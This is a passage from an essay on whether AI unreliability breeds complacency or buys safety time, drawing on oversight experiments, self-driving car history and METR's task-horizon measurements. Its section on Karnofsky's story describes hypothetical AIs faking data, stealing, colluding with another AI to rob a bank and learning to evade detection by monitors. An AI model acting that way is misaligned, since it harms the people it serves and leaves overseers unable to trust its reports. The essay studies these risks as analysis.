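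The risk can be highest when a system is reliable enough that its supervisor relaxes but not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. The share of tasks with an uncaught failure is the share that fail multiplied by the share of those failures the supervisor misses. Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures. Then 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better version fails on only 2% of tasks, but the supervisor has relaxed and misses 70% of the failures, 1.4% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. A version that failed on one task in 10,000 would be safer than either, even with no supervision.

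If supervisors already miss two thirds of failures, inattention can raise that share by a factor of at most 1.5, so halving the failure rate is certain to reduce uncaught errors per task. But people also give a dependable system more work and more authority. If the version that fails on 2% of tasks handles 1,000 tasks instead of 100, it produces 14 unnoticed errors where the original produced one. Slides from NASA on human responses to automation failure describe a similar trade-off, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The fatal Uber and Autopilot crashes are well-known examples.

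This kind of complacency can develop when failures are so rare that supervisors think the AI is too good to need checking. It therefore takes hold later than the kind Brooks's argument encourages, in which the public sees frequent failures and may conclude that AI is too feeble to be dangerous.

### Recent experiments with AI

The same problem appears when people supervise modern AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

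Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure didn't keep people alert for long, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so this is suggestive at best. Participants' catch rate did rise from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, but some of that improvement may have been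 practice.

In medicine the results are more mixed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians were more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, even when the advice was wrong. With a citation, they adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, and resisted incorrect recommendations 35% of the time, compared with 92%.

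*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested an AI aid for pathologists in a trial, found much less harm. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But these figures measure roughly f × m, the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that pathologists accepted. If the AI was seldom wrong, they could be tiny even if pathologists accepted a large share of its errors.

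In a randomised experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Better tools for reviewers may help, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways of supporting human judges, stresses how hard it is to help people who know that an AI is right most of the time.

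### Patching until nothing shows

Fixing problems can make developers overconfident. Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, tells a story in which customer-service AIs give false information, offer unsafe advice and insult people. Companies provoke this behaviour in tests and train the models against it. The problems become much rarer, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

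Later in the story, AIs do much of the world's research and their faults are more serious. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, and some that are supposed to find trading strategies steal money. Companies train against these faults too, and incidents become rare again. One character points to a chart of the decline and predicts that a big enough model will have no incidents. Another replies that the models may only be getting better at avoiding detection. When AIs at a bank later help another AI to rob it, some people dismiss the theft as an anomaly.

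The chart counts only the incidents people see, which equal the number that happen multiplied by the share they detect. Suppose a company sees 50 incidents one year and five the next. Incidents may have fallen from 100 to ten while the company kept detecting half of them, or there may have been 100 in both years while detection fell from 50% to 5%. To find out which, someone has to measure detection separately, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the monitors find, though this shows only how well they find faults like the planted ones.

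Early unreliability can make developers less careful because they learn from it that patching works. When a clumsy chatbot stops insulting customers, the problem has probably gone, because the chatbot wasn't hiding anything. Developers can't assume the same of a system that can work out when people are watching. Karnofsky wrote the story to help readers picture the danger, and he accepts that training might work as intended. The story explains how patches could mislead developers, but gives no evidence of how often they do.

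### Can failures alarm people instead?

The main reply to the complacency claim is that visible failures can frighten people into acting. A public failure shows that a company doesn't fully control its product, and gives regulators a specific event to investigate and a company to question. The official inquiries that followed one OpenAI incident in 2026 fit this view. So does an interview that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, in which an AI user said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things.

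Much of Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't apply to this reply. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which is a milestone that people agree means AGI is close, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot only has to persuade people that a certain harm is possible and that precautions are worth taking, even if they still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

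Yudkowsky argues that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number won't become careful after a hundred million of those numbers leak, because a country capable of responding well would have avoided the mistake. He calls this the "law of continued failure". It seems too strong, since participants in the coding experiment caught nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their earlier results. But they got quick, personal and unambiguous feedback, which governments rarely get. The law may be a fair guide to institutions without such feedback.

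Whether people are alarmed by failures or get used to them probably depends partly on how severe they are. Someone who meets small AI errors every day and comes to no harm learns to ignore them, while a single death can lead to an inquiry. It also depends on how capable the failure makes the system look. An assistant that miscounts the objects in a picture looks feeble, and people can easily conclude that AI is no threat, as some did after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. An agent that breaks into another company's network to finish its task looks capable and out of control. Ordinary unreliability produces many more failures that make AI look feeble, which gives some support to the claim that it makes people complacent.

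It also helps when the cause of a failure is clear. When the checks failed in the coding experiment, a comment explained the fault, and participants readily identified it. If the cause is disputed, everyone can keep the explanation they started with. In Karnofsky's story, people argue about whether readings of an AI's internals mean anything, and alarming readings change few minds.

Finally, the harm has to reach someone who can do something about it. One interviewee in the coding study would not use AI output directly for high-value work but was more relaxed about low-stakes tasks. But a task that is low-stakes for the user can be very important to someone else. If a faulty hiring tool rejects good candidates, the employer may never find out, and the candidates can't fix the tool. When a driverless taxi hits someone, the operator, the police and the newspapers usually know within hours.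 Early failures are therefore likely to lead to stricter rules for driverless taxis well before they do for hiring software, even if the hiring software does more harm in total.

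## What does the history of self-driving cars show?

Self-driving cars could do impressive things long before anyone could trust them, so their history is a good test of both claims. In 2007 cars drove themselves around a mock town, but the public in Phoenix could not hail a driverless one until 2020. In the years between, most companies ran out of money, some did careful safety work, and some cut corners.

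### From demonstration to product

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the modern effort with three races. In 2004 fifteen driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best got a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 six teams completed a course on a disused air base, where their cars had to obey traffic laws and share the streets with other vehicles. Google hired some of the leading engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which later became the company Waymo.

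A clean run is very weak evidence of reliability, though people could easily take it as a sign that a product was close. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n crash-free miles rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above 3/n. A car that drives 60 miles without a crash might still crash every 20 miles on average. According to Waymo's published figures, human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with the same confidence, that it was no worse.

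Companies promised products anyway. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. Ford announced in 2016 that cars without steering wheels would carry paying passengers by 2021, and General Motors planned in 2017 to run driverless taxis in big cities by 2019. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. In August 2025 it had about 2,000 cars in commercial service.

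Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, explained the gap in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. After a perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014, he thought the technology was nearly ready. He now describes progress as a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At two years per nine, a system that works 90% of the time needs another eight years to reach 99.999%. Nobody has shown that every nine takes equally long, but this crude rule would have given better forecasts than the companies did.

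If Google's 2014 car had been as dependable as it seemed on that ride, the company could perhaps have opened to the public in two or three years instead of six. So unreliability may have doubled the lead time (T) for robotaxis, which strongly supports the first part of the delay claim.

### Closures and growth

Waiting is expensive, and most of Waymo's early rivals couldn't afford it. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020. Argo AI closed in October 2022 after its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, although investors had once valued Cruise at $30 billion.

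Waymo had a very rich parent company, Alphabet, and kept going. It began public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that by February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were still testing in a few cities. In September Waymo reached 14 cities, according to its announcement *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

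In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts this 50% above September 2025. Growth has been uneven, though. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026, and Hubbard calculates that weekly California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level. The company still makes promises with deadlines. EVMagz quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying it was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of 2026. California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September.

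Waymo survived the closures partly because it could be patient, so its safety record is evidence of how a patient company used the delay, not how a typical one did.

### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, but below 50% by 2018. He lost the bets because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

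In 2023, a reader asked Christiano whether he would bet at even odds on July 2028, and he said yes. His median for ten of the 50 largest US cities was about two and a half years away, or roughly January 2026. He acknowledged that this estimate was shaky and that he had changed it within a minute of posting it.

The date the tenth city opened depends on which riders and cities count. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the company's first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas only a month or two after Christiano's median. However, Waymo began by inviting selected riders, and Christiano's terms were that "a member of the public" could hail a car. Orlando is also not among the 50 largest cities by population within city limits. Nashville would be a natural replacement, and Quartz (2026) listed it among 11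 cities with service by early July.

At most nine of Waymo's 11 cities were open to everyone on 8 July, when its *From the road* (2026) described a network of more than ten cities where anyone could download the app and hail a ride. Dallas didn't open to everyone until August and San Antonio until October, according to *From the road* for 4 August and 14 October. If cities that require an invitation don't count, the tenth city came no earlier than 4 August, or 14 October if Orlando is also excluded. Even on this strict reading, Christiano's 2023 median was only about nine months too early.

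Some of the bets also required a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Christiano proposed estimating this by multiplying the share of days on which the weather allows driving by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. A service that runs on 95% of days and covers 60% of endpoints scores 57% and passes. This measure is generous, because a commute has two ends. If a home and a workplace each have an independent 60% chance of being inside the area, the cars can serve only 36% of commutes. His median date for this version was about January 2027. Ten cities probably don't qualify yet, since CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't cover the whole of the cities it serves.

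The event Christiano gave a 60% chance in 2016 took about ten years instead of a little over seven. He blames the delay partly on the pandemic, which he says set back ride-hailing, so it was not all due to unreliable software. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been a reasonable forecast in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

His experience also complicates the usual story of hype. Most people he talked to in technology thought even odds were too optimistic, and the idea seemed crazy to the three who worked on self-driving cars. The companies' public promises were much bolder than these private opinions. Anyone who cites those promises as evidence that AI experts always expect too much may be relying on the claims of chief executives rather than the views of experts.

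### How engineers used the delay

The best use of the extra time was to work out how a company could justify removing the driver. Older safety engineering for cars mostly dealt with broken parts, such as a sensor that stops sending data. But a self-driving car can kill someone even when every part works as designed, for instance if low sun dazzles a camera and the software misses a pedestrian.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in full in 2022, addresses this type of failure. Engineers following the standard sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. Engineers can easily list a hazard like a child behind a parked car, but testers may have to encounter a person in a chicken costume chasing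 a dog across a junction, or something similar, before anyone thinks of it.

UL 4600, a standard from 2020, sets out what belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company that claims its car can operate at night in central Phoenix has to break this into smaller claims about seeing pedestrians, braking and recovering from a failed sensor, and support each with evidence. The standard requires the company to write down its reasoning so that others can find flaws in it, but doesn't set a number of test miles that proves a car safe.

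Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its system is ready, then checks that judgement against crash data. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle, in which experience on the road gradually adds to confidence. The researchers work for Waymo and the company decides when to launch, so this isn't the same as an outside regulator approving the car.

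Governments also improved the evidence by requiring companies to report crashes. California has required reports of test crashes since 2014. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Without these reports, outsiders would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish.

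### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The injury crash rates were 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for humans.

The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

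The percentages for serious crashes are based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94.8% reduction, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. For a count of three, the exact 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If we treat the human rate as known, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The same calculation for injury crashes, with about 183 where 1,024 were expected, gives 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark.

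Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The 3/n rule shows why. In 2016 the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Waymo has driven almost that far, but even one death raises the requirement, and the national rate covers roads unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

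An outside study supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), conducted for IIHS, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report trivial bumps that people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Because there were only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%.

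The results varied by city. IIHS gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that is for injury crashes over a longer period, so the two figures don't directly conflict.

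Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

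Some critics think the comparison sets too low a standard because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, sleepy or texting. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, instead complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Both views can be right, because the human average is a sensible standard for deciding whether robotaxis make today's roads safer but a poor one for deciding how safe they should become.

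Another objection is that many Waymos are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo replies that its counts include injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag fell by a similar 82%. Counting empty miles does make the service look better than counting only miles with a rider. If we apply the California share to all of Waymo's driving, it has about 1.29 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, which is still 66% below the human rate per mile.

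There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the places they serve. Waymo's researchers reported an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the figure is almost the same after 271 million. So the early safety work stayed relevant (R) as the system improved and spread, and it would have been wrong to dismiss it as premature in 2023.

### Uber, Tesla and Cruise

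Other companies used the same years much less carefully. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and lost track of her earlier path each time the label changed. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while Uber's own software was driving.

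A human operator sat behind the wheel to catch such mistakes, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it said resulted from an inadequate safety culture. The board criticised Uber's lack of protection against automation complacency, a problem researchers had studied for decades. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one.

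Uber knew that its car was unreliable, which is why it had an operator. Having an operator made it seem acceptable to test the car on public roads at night. After the car killed a pedestrian, Uber stopped testing for several months, then returned with two operators per car and working emergency braking. This supports the idea that failures make people more careful, but Uber could have taken both precautions before anyone died.

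Tesla released an unfinished system to ordinary drivers. Its Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. IIHS points out that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the driver warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

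Autopilot is an important exception to the delay claim. Unreliability kept robotaxis off the market for years, but it didn't stop Tesla from selling partial automation to huge numbers of people, because the driver remained responsible. That responsibility lowered Tesla's loss from a failure (L in the threshold formula) but not the loss to people on the road. Courts may shift some of that loss back to Tesla. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company partly liable for a 2019 death and ordered it to pay more than $240 million.

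Cruise's worst failure was partly dishonesty. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early public account and its first reports to NHTSA. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a criminal fine.

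The suspension shows how effective a regulator can be when it has the power to halt a deployment. One badly injured pedestrian was enough for California to take the driverless cars of Cruise, a leading company, off its roads, and Cruise never restarted the service. The case also shows why crash reporting needs penalties, since Cruise wrote the report and had the most to hide.

### What federal law still leaves out

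The federal government mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. NHTSA's guidance of 2016 and 2017 invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended requiring these assessments, but NHTSA left them voluntary. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version.

NHTSA's 2021 reporting order was an improvement, but it has serious gaps. In July 2026 IIHS described it as the only national tool for collecting reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and said it wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often the other companies' cars crash per mile. If one company reports 50 crashes and another reports ten, the second might be safer or might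 have driven much less.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses only crash reports to compare the mix of crash types for each reporting company with the mix for human drivers. The comparison needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Even the good data are hard to use. Teoh and colleagues first had to remove duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. Of the 736 public-road crashes left, only 22% were serious enough to compare with human crashes. They call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. A 2025 amendment to the order brought the threshold for reporting property damage closer to the one for human drivers, which should help. But for a few months that year, the reporting form had no zip code field, which researchers need to match crashes to local driving conditions.

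NHTSA still investigates particular dangers and can press companies to issue recalls. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, and another into Tesla's more advanced driver assistance after reports of cars running red lights. In January 2026 it began investigating a Waymo that had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA thus scrutinizes companies even when their average record is good. But each investigation began after something had gone wrong on the road, and the agency still can't tell from its routine data whether most companies' cars are becoming safer.

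Self-driving cars were delayed by more than ten years, but Washington used little of that time and didn't create a federal system that could measure the basic safety of every driverless fleet. It is hard to blame this on complacency about slow progress, since Congress fails to pass many bills and some lawmakers wanted light rules because they feared holding the industry back.

### Is driving solved?

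In the 2025 interview, Karpathy said that self-driving was "nowhere near done" and that he would count it as finished only at a scale where people no longer needed driving licences. He thought Waymo's small fleet was uneconomic. He also suspected that its empty driver's seats were a little deceptive, because people in remote centres helped the cars more than passengers realised.

Some of this now looks dated. Waymo has expanded from five metropolitan areas to 14 since he spoke, and now gives tens of thousands of rides a day in California alone. But its cars do still use remote help. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four per 100 rides or one every 206 miles. Waymo says that its staff give the car extra information in unusual situations and that the car remains autonomous. The rate per mile was the same in the last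 two quarters, so there was no sign over that short period that the cars were coming to need less help.

Critics also point to the limits on where the cars can go. Waymo's safety figures come from cities without much snow, and they exclude freeway miles because Waymo had driven too few. Its Denver service, which opened in September 2026, will be a much better test of winter driving. IIHS notes that no vehicle can yet drive itself under all conditions.

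The disagreement is mostly about what "solved" means. Waymo has a dependable service within chosen areas, with human help available, but nobody has a car that can replace a human driver everywhere. This matters for the delay claim because a technology can start to have large effects long before it meets the stricter definition. Robotaxis were competing with human taxi drivers in San Francisco while serious people still argued about whether self-driving cars worked.

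### How far does the comparison stretch?

Driving demands unusually high reliability. Mistakes happen in seconds, a bad one can kill, and the car can't undo it. Christiano warned in 2023 against concluding from this one example that reliability would hold back AI in general. Most driving is easy, and the hard part is never failing in the rare dangerous moments. A software engineer can run tests, think for an hour and throw away a bad draft, so Christiano saw little reason to expect the same bottleneck in software engineering.

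Karpathy partly disagrees. He thinks careful software work does resemble driving, because one mistake in a product can expose the private data of millions of people. He exempts casual programming, where little depends on the result. This distinction fits the threshold formula better than a general rule about software would.

Christiano thought that in many fields the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is larger than outsiders expect. He had underestimated it in driving after only 10 to 20 hours of reading, and had made similar mistakes in machine learning before he worked in the field. But he doubted that driving is an easy problem that we should expect AI to solve before harder intellectual work. Evolution has made humans excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so we may underrate how hard those things are. If so, we can infer little from slow progress on self-driving cars about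 how soon AI can do science.

Self-driving cars also have tighter hardware limits than language models. A car's computer has to fit in the car and can't use so much power that it cuts the driving range. A language model can run in a data centre, where a company can use far more computing power on a hard question. Developers of general AI can therefore improve reliability by using more computing power, which car makers can do only sparingly.

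A self-driving car's mistakes are also much easier to see and to express as a rate than those of a hiring tool or an AI adviser. Researchers can divide Waymo's crashes by the miles its cars drive, but they have no obvious equivalent unit for AI advice.

A safety record like Waymo's is also harder to build for general AI systems. Waymo has spent 17 years on one task, and it pools crashes from many versions of its software to get enough data. General AI systems do thousands of different jobs, and developers replace them every few months. A developer would probably retire a model before anyone had collected the equivalent of 271 million miles of data on it, and it is much less clear than with Waymo that the figures would apply to the next version.

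Experts also disagreed with Christiano in opposite directions in the two cases. In 2016 the people building self-driving cars thought he was too optimistic about them. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have an economic impact like that of cheap simulated human experts, and the researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. Insiders can be wrong, and they may be the people most excited by a technology. Still, many of the sceptics about self-driving cars worked on them, which matters when the cars are cited as a case of sceptics being right.

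The comparison is most useful for AI jobs that, like driving, can cause physical harm and require someone to approve the system first. For those jobs, a delay of several years is plausible. The comparison is least useful for work inside an AI laboratory. Cruise needed California's permission to put each driverless car on a public street, and lost it within weeks of a crash. A laboratory needs no permit to let an unreliable model run experiments on the laboratory's own computers, and outsiders may hear about a failure only if the laboratory tells them.

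## How reliable are AI agents, and how long will the shortfall last?

AI agents have no equivalent of crashes per mile, so researchers measure their reliability in less direct ways. The best-known measurements come from tests that a program can grade. They suggest that agents could take two to six years to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding almost always. Measurements of real work suggest slower progress.

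### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can, and takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated.

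Longer tasks are generally harder for agents, so METR fits a curve that relates length to success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which success is four times as likely as failure.

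When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of earlier models. On the curve that these two points determine, halving a task's length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8, so it would finish a one-hour task about 66% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. METR's professionals also come to each task without background knowledge, so two hours is how long a new hire might need, not someone who already knows the code.

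METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the grading program wrongly failed 2% of correct answers, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

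### How fast are the horizons growing?

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks.

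In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, nearly twice the original pace. The update also added much longer tasks, which METR needed. It had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it estimated would take them eight hours or more.

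Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By February, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the model's successor, Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the best horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

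The jump to 12 hours was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which was METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the individual results. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. These results could therefore be a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but also to supervise Opus 4.6 on tasks that would take a person a day.

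Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. One person usually has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, and almost any project that takes years consists of shorter ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide up the work and keep good records, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it works even fairly well, the horizon will stop being a good guide to the size of project AI can take on.

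### What the statistical critics found

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

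GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then came from crossing this easy stretch. That is a reason for caution about the 131-day figure, but it doesn't show that progress is slowing, because the best models passed the easy stretch in 2025 and their horizons kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, though their estimates predict held-out results better than METR's method does.

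Another weakness is that METR treats the human times as exact, even though it bases many on a handful of attempts and uses an expert's guess for 29% of the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were far less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. It would be unwise to take a 12-hour horizon literally, but the growth rate looks fairly solid for this kind of task.

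Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, and they did poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

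Safety work also depends on judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. If agents get better at engineering tasks whose results can be checked long before they get better at choosing research directions, they will probably speed up AI development more than safety work.

### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

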